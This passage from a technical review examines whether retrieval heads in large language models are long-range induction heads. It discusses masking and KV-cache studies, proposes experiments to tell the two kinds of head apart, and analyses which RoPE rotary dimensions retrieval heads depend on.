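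On size, they say that Olsson and colleagues focused on models with fewer than a billion parameters, while their own have between 7 and 34 billion. Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence did come from small models, but they looked at 34 transformers, some with 40 layers, eight more than Llama-2-7B has. Crosbie and Shutova have since found induction heads in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. In any case, the size of the models in a study doesn't bear on whether two kinds of head work in the same way.

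Wu and colleagues say that Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, while most of their own tests are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt has no worked examples. This contrast uses "in-context learning" more narrowly than Olsson and colleagues do. They define it as the fall in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which doesn't need to contain examples of a task. A model that answers a needle question fits this definition because it uses earlier text to predict later text. Wu and colleagues are right that Olsson and colleagues didn't study long documents, question answering or chain-of-thought reasoning. This is a good reason to do the new experiments, but it is again a difference in what researchers tested.

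Only the last point is about what the heads do. Wu and colleagues write that retrieval heads redirect information "without directly executing inference programs". In the 2024 version, they describe induction heads as implementing "an implicit program induction algorithm". This seems to misread the name. Olsson and colleagues chose "induction" by analogy with inductive reasoning (B followed A before, so B will probably follow A again). They describe the head as applying one simple rule whatever A and B are, so it doesn't infer a program. If following a fixed rule counts as executing a program, retrieval heads do that too, since Wu and colleagues conclude that these heads implement a "conditional copy algorithm".

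The word "conditional" is more useful for distinguishing retrieval heads from induction heads. An induction head copies when the current text matches earlier text. If retrieval heads copy when a question calls for a passage, whether or not the current text matches it, then the two differ in how they select what to copy.

### Cases that would separate them

The predictions below are for two extreme versions of a retrieval head, one that matches only on recent text and one that matches only on the question.

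| Case | Matches recent text | Matches on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens, no question | attends to the token that followed the earlier copy | no particular pattern |
| First answer token, question shares no words with the needle | attends to the first token of the text, or to a wrong place | attends to the answer |
| Two passages with the same words before the answer | can't choose between them | chooses the right one |
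| Translation of a passage | with loose matching, follows the original word by word | stays on the passage, in no fixed order |
| A chain of look-ups after one question | finds each link from the one before | can't tell which link comes next |

Repeated random tokens are the easiest case to test. A head that passes can do induction but, as *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns, may do something different on other text, such as a contract. Failing is stronger evidence against the idea that retrieval heads are induction heads than passing is for it, though some heads might not respond normally to such strange text.

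A question that shares no words with the needle tests whether a head can find the first answer token without matching recent text. Evaluations should report results for that token separately, because once the model has written a word or two of the passage, an induction head can find the next token by matching. A head that fails only on the first token of a ten-token answer would still score 0.9. Benchmarks such as NoLiMa avoid most of this problem because the answer is a single name.

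A cleaner test uses two passages with the same wording. Suppose the text says "Anna's locker code is 4172" in one place and "Ben's locker code is 9305" in another, and the user asks for Ben's code. If the experimenter starts the model's answer with "The locker code is", the last three words match both passages, and only the question identifies 9305 as the answer. A head that attends to the 9 must be using the question, directly or through earlier heads. If the answer began with "Ben's locker code is", a head could find the 9 by matching the whole phrase, so the experimenter has to control the opening words.

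Paraphrase and translation are harder to use for telling retrieval heads from induction heads. Both kinds of head would get low retrieval scores, because the score counts only literal copies, as Gema and colleagues emphasise. Researchers would have to look at the attention weights directly, and even then loose induction can explain some translation.

Wu and colleagues say that retrieval heads are also active when a model paraphrases, and they give a few examples of what happens when those heads are masked. In one, the model has to reword a sentence about a lake with healing waters. With 100 random heads masked, it changes "crystal-clear" to "limpid" but keeps the last nine words of the original. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it invents a waterfall on a plateau. This shows that the masked heads matter for paraphrasing. But much of a paraphrase is ordinary copying, including names like "Virelia's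 Crescent Lake", so the damage could come from masking heads that only copy.

The task used by Ye and colleagues comes closest to the chain of look-ups. They gave models a list of edges in a graph, with a start and an end point, and asked for the path between them. Each node on the path has exactly one outgoing edge, so the model only has to find the current node in the list and copy the next node. The edge the model needs changes at every step, while the question stays the same.

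Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, its QRHead heads still ranked the correct edge among the 5% that got the most attention, though that edge's share of attention fell sharply. Researchers originally picked these heads because they attend from the question to the evidence. Here their attention also followed what the model had just written, as an induction head's would. But the top 5% is a lenient standard, and Ye and colleagues compared these heads only with random ones, so induction heads might have done just as well.

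## What do measurements say about whether they are the same heads?

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats retrieval heads and induction heads as the same almost by definition. For models with RoPE, it calls a head a retrieval head if it is a strong induction head or a strong echo head. The goal was to shrink the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of past tokens and can outgrow the model's parameters on long texts. If only a few heads use distant tokens, the other heads can discard the keys and values of those tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore needed a quick way to find the heads that look far back, and they used repeated random tokens instead of needles.

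### Induction over thousands of tokens

Tang and colleagues run the model on a block of random tokens (2,500, for example) repeated four times, and compute two averages for each head.

- The echo score is the attention weight from each token to an earlier copy of the same token.
- The induction score is the attention weight from each token to the token that followed the earlier copy.

Their retrieval heads are the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 143 induction heads and 10 echo heads.

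With 2,500-token blocks, the nearest correct target for an induction head lies 2,499 tokens back, so a high score shows that a head can do induction over thousands of tokens, which Olsson and colleagues' short-range test can't show.

The offset of one token is easy to get wrong here too. In Tang and colleagues' example, the current token is B and the next is C. The echo head attends to the earlier B and the induction head to the earlier C. But one sentence of their definition has the induction head attending to a token "immediately succeeded by the current token", which would be the token before B. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) describes the method correctly in words, but its formula has the same error. For a token at position 6,000 and a block of 2,500, the earlier copy is at 3,500 and the induction target is at 3,501, but the formula gives 3,499. The paper uses this formula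 to build a baseline called RAZOR, so the baseline's results are not a clean test of whether induction heads retrieve.

For models that use ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE, Tang and colleagues define retrieval heads without mentioning induction. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows with distance, at a rate l_h that differs between heads:

score = q · k − l_h (m − n)

Because q · k has an upper limit, each head has a distance beyond which no token can get more than, say, 0.1% of its attention. Tang and colleagues compute this distance, the head's reach, from its parameters and call the heads with the longest reach retrieval heads. This suggests that they were looking for heads with a long reach, and that they use the induction score to find such heads in RoPE models, where reach can't be computed from the parameters.

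### Hiding the distant text from the other heads

RazorAttention keeps the full cache for retrieval heads. For each of the remaining heads, it keeps the first four tokens of the text and a window of recent tokens, which is a fifth of the text or 4,000 tokens, whichever is larger. It averages the keys and values of the tokens that head drops into a single "compensation token", which the softmax counts once for each dropped token.

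For a text of 20,000 tokens or more, the share of the cache that remains is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32

This is a compression of 1/0.32, or 3.125 times, the figure that Tang and colleagues report. The saving is 68%, slightly less than the "over 70%" in their abstract. Shorter texts save less because of the 4,000-token minimum. At 8,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a compression of about 1.7 times.

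In a first experiment, without the compensation token, Tang and colleagues varied which heads kept a full cache, limited the others to the last 4,000 tokens, and measured question answering on long documents.

| Heads that keep a full cache | Score on MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|
| all | 46.94 |
| retrieval heads | 45.48 |
| random heads | 40.70 |
| none | 40.81 |

Giving random heads access to the whole text was no better than giving no heads access. Giving access to the heads with high induction or echo scores recovered about three quarters of the loss.

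They then varied the number of induction heads and ran the complete method on needle tests with Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

| Heads that keep a full cache | Needle score |
|---|---|
| 1% echo, 5% induction | 69.54 |
| 1% echo, 8% induction | 78.40 |
| 1% echo, 11% induction | 84.55 |
| 1% echo, 14% induction | 86.59 |
| all heads | 87.05 |

This is the best evidence that retrieval heads are mostly a subset of long-range induction heads. If copying distant needles had depended on a head outside the protected 15%, the score should have fallen well below 87, because that head could no longer attend to the needle. So either nearly all the essential heads were inside the protected set, or heads inside it could compensate for the loss of those outside.

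The result is limited, though, because every head keeps the last fifth of the text, so tests with the needle there can't show which heads retrieve. The protected set is also large, at 153 heads, whereas Wu and colleagues' threshold picks out about 33 in Llama-2-7B-80K. The experiment gives no reason to think that the other 120 or so copy needles. The score also kept rising from 5% to 14%, which suggests that some useful heads rank fairly low on induction.

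Tang and colleagues also didn't mask any heads, so the unprotected heads still wrote to the residual stream. That output matters, because needle scores fell clearly without the compensation token, even when the retrieval heads kept everything. The compensation token is an average over thousands of tokens, so it can hardly store a needle's wording. It probably helps by keeping the other heads' output close to normal, much as mean ablation does less damage than zeroing.

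### Why would echo heads help?

Protecting the top 1% of echo heads clearly improved the needle results of Llama-2-7B-80K. Tang and colleagues, citing Olsson and colleagues, suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. But the circuit Olsson and colleagues describe depends on previous-token heads, which RazorAttention never affects because every head keeps its recent tokens.

Echo heads might instead contribute by signaling to later layers that the current token has appeared before, or some of them may also do induction. A head that ranked in the top 1% for echo and just outside the top 14% for induction would have both abilities. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changes only which caches stay complete.

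The complete method barely lowered average scores on the long-document tasks in the LongBench benchmark. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat averaged 35.87 with it, compared with 36.03 with the full cache and 17.00 with StreamingLLM, which limits every head to the first few tokens and a recent window. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 34.86, compared with 35.44 with the full cache.

The Llama-3 result is weaker evidence about individual heads because four heads in that model share each set of keys and values, and Tang and colleagues protect all four if any one qualifies. If 15% of heads qualified and were scattered at random, 48% of the groups would contain at least one and be protected (1 − 0.85⁴). The true share may be lower if qualifying heads cluster, but it is likely to be much larger than 15%.

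### Masking induction heads in an ordered list

Masking induction heads tests more directly what they do. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B by induction score, using 1,000 common tokens repeated twice. They then masked the top-ranked heads and, as a control, random heads from outside the top 300.

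In the first task, the model reads 500 common English words in random order, then the word at position 250 again. An induction head would raise the probability of the word that came next in the list, 249 tokens back. Bajaj and colleagues averaged that probability over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words. These are the figures for the base models.

| Model | Intact | 100 induction heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
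|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Gemma is the only base model that assigns the next word a substantial probability, and masking its induction heads reduces that probability to nearly zero. But masking 100 random heads lowers it almost as much. The difference is much clearer at 30 heads, where the probability is 0.21% with induction heads masked and 2.16% with random heads masked. Qwen and Mistral show the expected pattern at very low probabilities, and Llama has almost no preference for the next word even without masking. Among the instruction-tuned models, the effect is largest in Mistral, where the probability falls from about 4.3% with one induction head masked to 1.4% with 100 masked. With 100 random heads masked, it is 6.9%.

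In most models, masking random heads made the next word more likely. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads with low induction scores normally work against induction. This is plausible, but there are two reasons to be careful with the numbers.

The first is the random control, where masking 200 random heads gives the same probability as masking 300, to five decimal places, in all four base models. Such a match would be very unlikely if the larger run had masked 100 more heads. If the control masked fewer heads than intended, it was too mild, and the comparison exaggerates how specific the damage is to induction heads.

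The second is the induction score. Bajaj and colleagues define it as the average attention weight on the correct token, and report a mean of 0.54 for the heads of base Mistral, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the scores follow that definition, nearly every head in the model puts about half of its attention on that one token. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that only about 15% of heads make real use of distant text. The published scores may have been rescaled, which wouldn't affect the ranking of the heads, but an error in the calculation could.

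### Reciting a list

The second task is closer to what a retrieval head does, because the model has to write out a passage. Each prompt contains ten lists of 14 different letters. The first nine are each followed by a copy, and the model has to copy the tenth. Only Llama and Qwen learned the task reliably. Bajaj and colleagues measured how often the model, after writing a letter, wrote the one that followed it in the list.

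| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads masked | 50 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the instruction-tuned models, masking 50 induction heads lowers scores much more than masking 50 random heads. The pattern is less regular at other numbers. With 25 heads masked, base Llama did slightly better without its induction heads (0.54) than without random ones (0.46). With 100 masked, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.25 without induction heads and 0.00 without random ones, so masking that many heads breaks the model whichever heads they are. The averages come from only 50 prompts, and the standard deviations are often 0.3 or more.

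For this task, a head has to match more than one letter or favour the most recent list. The lists draw from 25 letters, so any letter appears in about five of the nine earlier lists. Each of those lists appears twice, which makes about ten earlier occurrences, mostly followed by the wrong letter. Unlike in a needle test, the right list is only a few tokens away from its copy.

### A cue of two tokens

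Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had already tested the choice between matches more directly. They hid five three-token "episodes" in random text, 200 tokens apart. The first token of each episode was unique, the second was the same in all five, and the third was a unique target. For example, the episodes might be BAH, CAF, XAM, GAD and RAP. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, such as XA. Matching on A alone leaves five candidates, so the model needs X to identify M as the answer.

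Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the right target the highest probability in most positions, even when it was several hundred tokens back. When Bajaj and colleagues masked up to 100 heads with high induction scores, the probability often spread over the targets of all five episodes. Masking random heads generally had less effect, although masking 50 or 100 of them sometimes disrupted the output considerably. This suggests that at least some high-induction heads do more than match one token, which heads with retrieval scores above 0.9 must also do.

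The same study also used a simpler test, in which one token occurs repeatedly among random ones. The probability the model gave to tokens that had followed the repeated token fell more after masking induction heads than after masking random heads in 13 of 16 combinations of model and number of heads. The differences were tiny, with a median of 0.0000352 and a maximum of 0.000226. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but differences this small are a poor guide to whether a model would copy a sentence when asked to.

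State-space models, which have no ordinary attention heads, also favoured the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Masking a small fraction of their internal channels reduced this preference. So a model can show induction-like behaviour without induction heads.

### More than one way to copy

Results on the lists of common words also suggest that echo and induction compete inside the same model. Base Mistral put its highest probability on the repeated word itself, as an echo head would. The highest probability moved to the next word when Bajaj and colleagues masked 100 random heads, and it was also on the next word in the instruction-tuned version. Masking induction heads in base Mistral and Llama made the models more likely to repeat the current word.

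This fits with Tang and colleagues' decision to treat echo and induction heads as separate types. It also means that masking induction heads can expose another copying behaviour that those heads had been outweighing, so an experiment that records only whether the right answer disappeared will miss part of the effect.

### What two top-ranked lists can hide

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The same kind of comparison is needed for retrieval heads. A function-vector head carries a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as "give the opposite of this word".

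To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, then insert that average into a prompt whose example answers are in the wrong order. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. A head with a high score can therefore convey the task even when the examples don't demonstrate it.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models they shared no heads, and in the others they shared 5% to 15%, which would be one to three heads out of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. The two scores were still related, because in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

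This matters for RazorAttention because its 14% cut-off includes every head above the 86th percentile. A typical function-vector head would therefore count as an induction head, and so as a retrieval head, although it conveys which task to do rather than copying a passage. Yin and Steinhardt repeated a block of 50 tokens, so the ranking might differ on a block of 2,500. The result also shows that comparing two short lists can make head types look more separate than they are. A fair comparison of retrieval heads and induction heads would report each group's percentile on the other score as well as the overlap.

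Yin and Steinhardt then masked induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing heads that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, masking the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as masking random heads did. Masking the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot. They conclude that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, credited induction heads with some effects that came from heads that were both kinds at once.

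The results changed under Olsson and colleagues' broader measure of in-context learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, masking induction heads lowered performance on this measure more than masking function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. So induction heads matter for using earlier text in general, but much less for following a demonstrated task.

The same design would work for retrieval heads. Researchers could mask the strongest retrieval heads that have modest induction scores, separately mask the strongest induction heads that have modest retrieval scores, and run a needle test after each. If the model fails only when the first group is masked, retrieval needs something that the induction score doesn't measure. If it passes both times, the heads that matter are probably the ones that rank high on both scores.

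### When the heads form

If retrieval heads are induction heads, the two should appear together in training, or retrieval should grow out of induction. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form very early. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw them at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

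Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction may help a head learn something more useful, after which the head abandons induction. Alternatively, the head may keep doing both, and its induction score falls because its attention is now divided. They consider the second explanation harder to reconcile with the damage from masking function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

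A retrieval head could begin as an induction head, learn to use the question, and end with only a moderate induction score. Tests on finished models would not reveal this history. Wu and colleagues' comparison of base models with their variants shows that the heads exist by the end of pretraining, but not when they formed.

OLMo-2 is a good model for studying this question because its developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. To show that retrieval heads and induction heads share an origin, the checkpoints would have to reach back to the first few billion tokens, when induction heads form. Researchers would also have to track individual heads, because the number of heads can stay the same while the heads themselves change. The counts are also imprecise. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reports a count for the finished model that varies by more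 than ten with the lengths of the test texts, so a difference of ten between two checkpoints may not reflect a real change.

### Scoring the same heads both ways

The simplest missing measurement is a plot of each head's induction score against its retrieval score. Tang and colleagues, both studies by Bajaj and colleagues, and Yin and Steinhardt rank heads by induction but don't report retrieval scores. Bayram describes retrieval heads as related to induction heads but distinct, and writes that the two "need not coincide". He presents this as a difference in definition and doesn't claim to have tested it.

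If induction and retrieval were unrelated, about five of the 33 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K would by chance rank in the top 15% of heads by induction score, whereas nearly all 33 would if retrieval heads were simply the best long-range induction heads. The induction test would need repeated blocks of several thousand tokens, since a short-range test would also give high scores to heads that can't attend to a distant needle.

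Depth doesn't settle whether retrieval heads and induction heads are the same. Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early and middle layers, and six or seven of the ten strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K are in the first half, depending on whether layer numbers start at zero or one. But Bajaj and colleagues found that masking induction heads in only the upper or only the lower half of a model did less damage than masking the same number across all layers. Heads that do induction seem to be spread through the network, so they would overlap in depth with almost any other group.

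### Removing the mark that induction needs

Even a perfect correlation between the two scores would show only that the same heads do both jobs, not that they do them in the same way. A more decisive test is to mask the previous-token heads and see whether copying from a distance fails. An induction head relies on those heads for the information that "Dolores" comes before "Park", but a head that finds the needle by its topic doesn't.

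The masking studies above can't show whether retrieval heads and induction heads are the same, because they choose heads by induction or function-vector score, and a head that always attends one token back has an induction score close to zero. RazorAttention leaves such heads intact.

Masking previous-token heads everywhere might hurt performance on any task, because models probably use these heads for much else, including joining up words that span several tokens. The circuit suggests a narrower test. The output that matters for retrieval is at the needle's own tokens, so an experimenter can replace the previous-token heads' output with its average at those positions and leave the rest of the text alone. Repeating this on a haystack passage of equal length would show whether the damage is specific to the needle, and repeating it with random heads from the same layers would show whether it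 is specific to previous-token heads.

What the retrieval heads then attend to would be informative. Suppose the model has just written "Dolores".

| Where the retrieval heads attend after the marks are gone | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| still "Park" | they don't rely on previous-token heads, or other heads supply the same information |
| another word in the needle | they find the passage from the question and use the marks to keep their place |
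| somewhere in the haystack | they find the passage by matching recent text, as induction heads do |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because the averaged output may also have carried information about the sentence's topic. An experimenter can check this by asking a question that shares no words with the needle and looking at the first token of the answer. If the heads still find that token without the marks but miss the later ones, the topic information has survived and the later failures come from broken matching.

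The first row is also ambiguous, because a head that matches the last three tokens can still use marks from heads that attend two and three tokens back. The experimenter would have to remove the short-range heads' contributions to the needle in steps, until the copying fails or no such heads remain.

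## Which rotary dimensions do retrieval heads depend on?

A retrieval head finds a passage by comparing a query at the end of the text with keys that may be thousands of tokens back. When that distance is unpredictable, RoPE preserves a match in some pairs of dimensions and disrupts it in others, so some pairs should matter much more than others. Masking experiments show that they do, but it is less clear what the important pairs contribute.

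### What rotation does to a match

Take pair i of a head. Let the query's two numbers in that pair be q₁ and q₂, and the key's be k₁ and k₂. Write D for the distance between the two tokens and w_i for the pair's frequency, the angle it turns per token. The pair then adds this amount to the attention score:

a_i cos(w_i D) + c_i sin(w_i D)

where a_i = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and c_i = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

The head's score, before division by √d, is the sum of these terms over all its pairs. *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to measure each pair's contribution. The query and key determine a_i and c_i, and distance affects the score only through the cosine and sine. The coefficient a_i is the ordinary dot product, which is what the pair would contribute without rotation.

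Suppose a query and key match perfectly in one pair, so that a_i = 1 and c_i = 0. The fastest pair contributes 0.56 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, −0.39 at 1,001 and −0.99 at 1,002. No choice of query and key can make this pair raise the score at every distance the needle might be, because its contribution averages zero over a full turn. In a 128-dimensional head with a base of 500,000, the slowest pair turns by about 0.6 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so it contributes more than 0.999 at any distance in that range.

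RoPE doesn't stop a head from attending far back, but it does limit which dimensions the head can use to match queries with keys when the distance between them varies. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), by Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, shows that the common explanation of RoPE, that it makes attention fade with distance, holds when the query and key already point the same way but not in general. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any distance there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance.

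### Counting the slow pairs

A matched pair helps until it has turned by a quarter-turn, where the cosine reaches zero, and then it counts against the match. We can therefore count the pairs that a head can rely on over a given length of text as those that turn by less than a quarter-turn over that length. The table covers heads with 128 dimensions, or 64 pairs.

| Base | Models | Slowest wavelength (tokens) | Pairs under a quarter-turn over 4,096 tokens | Over 100,000 tokens |
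|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Llama-2 | 54,000 | 9 | 0 |
| 500,000 | Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 | 2.6 million | 25 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | Qwen2.5 | 5.1 million | 27 | 12 |

The slowest pair at base 10,000 has a wavelength of 2π × 10,000^(126/128), or about 54,000 tokens. It makes nearly two full turns over 100,000 tokens, so no pair keeps a match across the whole text. Barbero and colleagues make the same point about a context of 128,000 tokens and suggest that this is why Llama 3's developers raised the base to 500,000.

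The quarter-turn rule is slightly too strict. A head can build a fixed offset into its queries, so that a pair goes from a quarter-turn behind the match to a quarter-turn ahead of it and its contribution stays positive over half a turn. This raises the counts for 4,096 tokens to 14, 29 and 30. The figures also assume plain RoPE, but Llama-3.1 slows some of its pairs further.

### Removing the fastest and slowest dimensions

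Chiang and Yogatama predicted that the fast dimensions would be nearly useless for attention over long distances, and first tested this without any text. They trained an attention model with 128 dimensions to memorise 1,000 sets of query, key and value vectors. At each step the model received a random 128 of the key-value pairs, at positions up to 2,048, and had to pick out the value that matched a given query. In one version they applied RoPE to the keys, and in the other they used no position information.

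With RoPE, the model learned smaller weights for the fast dimensions. Removing them barely changed its error, while removing the slow ones raised it a lot. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE. Position isn't useful for the task, so the difference comes from the rotation alone.

They then tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Their detector scores a head by how much attention goes from the question and answer to the documents and instructions, ignoring the first token of the text, and they counted heads scoring above 0.5 as retrieval heads. This is a looser test than the copy score, since it doesn't require the head to attend to the right document. They masked either the fastest or the slowest dimensions in these heads. The table gives accuracy averaged over tests with the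 answer in the first, tenth and twentieth document.

| Model | Intact | 16 fastest masked | 32 fastest masked | 16 slowest masked | 32 slowest masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.09 | 54.95 | 53.39 | 27.70 | 15.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.66 | 56.86 | 56.90 | 46.15 | 36.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.72 | 61.31 | 56.53 | 19.91 | 0.58 |

Masking the fastest eighth of the rotary dimensions slightly improved accuracy in all three models. Masking the slowest eighth halved Llama's accuracy and cut Qwen's by two thirds. When the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 was tested with the answer in the first document, its accuracy was 78.04 with no masking, 80.26 with the fastest 64 dimensions (half the head) masked, and 43.09 with the slowest 64 masked.

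Bayram points out that experiments like this can target the wrong dimensions, because common RoPE software stores the two members of a pair 64 places apart. The first 16 numbers in memory are therefore not the eight fastest pairs. Chiang and Yogatama say in a footnote that they assume the dimensions are ordered by speed, and the OLMo-2-32B result suggests that they did sort them. If they had used storage order, the first and last 64 dimensions would each contain one member of every pair, with no obvious reason for one set to be dispensable and the other essential.

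Distance matters in Llama much as the calculation predicts. Masking the 16 slowest dimensions cut its accuracy from 60.49 to 13.82 when the answer was in the first document, farthest from the question. When the answer was in the last document, right before the question, accuracy rose from 48.59 to 51.98. OLMo-2-7B lost little with a nearby answer (57.21 to 56.12). This makes sense because medium-speed pairs still hold a match over a few hundred tokens.

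Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its accuracy fell to about 20 wherever the answer was. The results on GSM8K, whose problems are short, don't fit it either. Masking the 16 slowest dimensions lowered Llama's score there from 59.74 to 0.91 and Qwen's from 81.80 to 6.14. The first version of the paper described the slow dimensions as less crucial at short distances. Chiang and Yogatama added GSM8K after a reviewer asked for a task without a long context, and in the final version they call these dimensions crucial even there. So the heads seem to use the slow dimensions for much of their matching at every distance, and the faster ones can sometimes compensate when the answer is close.

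### Zeroing dimensions in OLMo's retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama did not include controls that removed an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions or removed the same dimensions from other heads. Bayram added both controls in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, using his random-passphrase needle test. He placed the needle in the middle of 4,096-token texts and ran 200 tests per condition.

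OLMo-2-7B still answered every test correctly after 16 dimensions were zeroed in one head at a time. Zeroing the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads at once, out of about 84 detected, lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.885. The average fall across three random seeds was 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Zeroing the 16 fastest-rotating dimensions, 16 random ones or the 16 with the largest query weights in the same 30 heads left recall at 1.00. Zeroing the 16 slowest in 30 other heads from the same layers also had no effect.

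The damage grew quickly as he zeroed more dimensions.

| Dimensions zeroed in each of 30 heads | Recall, slowest zeroed | Recall, random zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing 32 random dimensions removes, on average, 8 of the slowest 32, and affects recall about as much as zeroing the slowest 8. The number of slow dimensions left intact therefore seems to predict recall fairly well, at least when no more than about 8 are zeroed.

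The table also suggests that the match is concentrated among the very slowest pairs. At a distance of about 2,000 tokens, 29 of OLMo's pairs rotate by less than a quarter-turn. Zeroing the slowest 32 dimensions removes 16 of these pairs and leaves 13 that could in principle support a match, yet recall falls to 0.175.

Large query weights were a poor guide to which dimensions matter. Chiang and Yogatama had used weight size as a first indication of a dimension's importance, and slow dimensions do have larger weights on average. But the dimensions with the very largest weights were dispensable in this test. Bayram also found that retrieval heads had larger average weights than other heads in OLMo and smaller ones in Qwen. The difference was not significant in the two Llama models.

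To check whether the patch damages the model generally, he measured perplexity on ordinary text without a needle. In OLMo it rose by 0.9%, so the slow dimensions of these 30 heads contribute little to ordinary prediction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same patch lowered recall to 0.31 on average, compared with 0.92 when applied to other heads from the same layers. It also raised perplexity by about 10%, which fits Qwen's collapse on GSM8K, so the slow dimensions of Qwen's retrieval heads contribute to more than retrieval.

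Qwen's recall of 0.31 is surprisingly low, given that recall was still 0.58 in the knockout with all 58 detected heads removed. The knockout average also included shorter texts, which may explain part of the gap. In addition, unlike a removed head, a head with damaged matching still writes whatever it finds in the wrong place, which could push the model towards wrong characters.

### How many heads the patch covers

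Bayram's first try at the 30-head patch on Mistral-7B had almost no effect. He had detected about 97 retrieval heads in that model, so the patch left more than two thirds of them untouched. He then varied the share of heads he patched. The last column gives recall with the slow dimensions zeroed minus recall with the fast ones zeroed.

| Model | Share of detected heads patched | Difference in recall |
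|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | −0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | −0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | −0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | −0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | −0.69 |

The undamaged heads can evidently handle retrieval on their own until too few are left. Finding no effect from patching a few heads is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use its slow dimensions.

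When he patched half the detected heads, the difference was negative in all five models he tried: OLMo-2-7B (−0.125), Qwen2.5-7B (−0.72), Qwen2.5-14B (−0.585), Gemma-2-9B (−0.195) and Mistral-7B (−0.14). Gemma's heads have 256 dimensions, so he zeroed 32 in each to keep the zeroed share at one eighth.

The sizes of these effects are not reliable. Another run at the same nominal setting gave −0.925 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.205 for Mistral. In the five-model comparison, zeroing the slow dimensions of Mistral's control heads lowered recall to 0.00, so the control did more damage than the patch itself. Bayram attributes this to his detector, as he does Mistral's other failed control. He claims only that the direction of the effect is the same in all five models, which is a fair reading of single runs. Qwen2.5-7B's recall fell further, to 0.22, on texts of 8,192 tokens, also in a single run.

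### Long-range position or content?

Researchers agree that retrieval heads need their slow pairs, but they explain it in two ways.

On the first account, the slow pairs are the dimensions that, in Bayram's words, "encode long-range position". A slow pair could distinguish a token 3,000 places back from one 30,000 places back. A fast pair could not, because, like the second hand of a clock, it goes round too many times over those distances.

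On the second account, the slow pairs carry the content that queries and keys match on. Rotation barely changes these pairs, so a query can still match a key thousands of tokens away. Barbero and colleagues take this view. They measured the lengths of the query and key vectors in each pair in Gemma 7B and found that most of the length is in the slow pairs. The heads that stood out for using the fastest pairs attended by position alone, for instance to the previous token regardless of its content.

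Both accounts predict that zeroing the slow pairs will destroy recall, because zeroing removes both the content and the rotation. Bayram's argument that a lookup needs pairs that haven't "wrapped around" also fits both accounts, since a pair that has barely turned preserves a match and gives an unambiguous distance.

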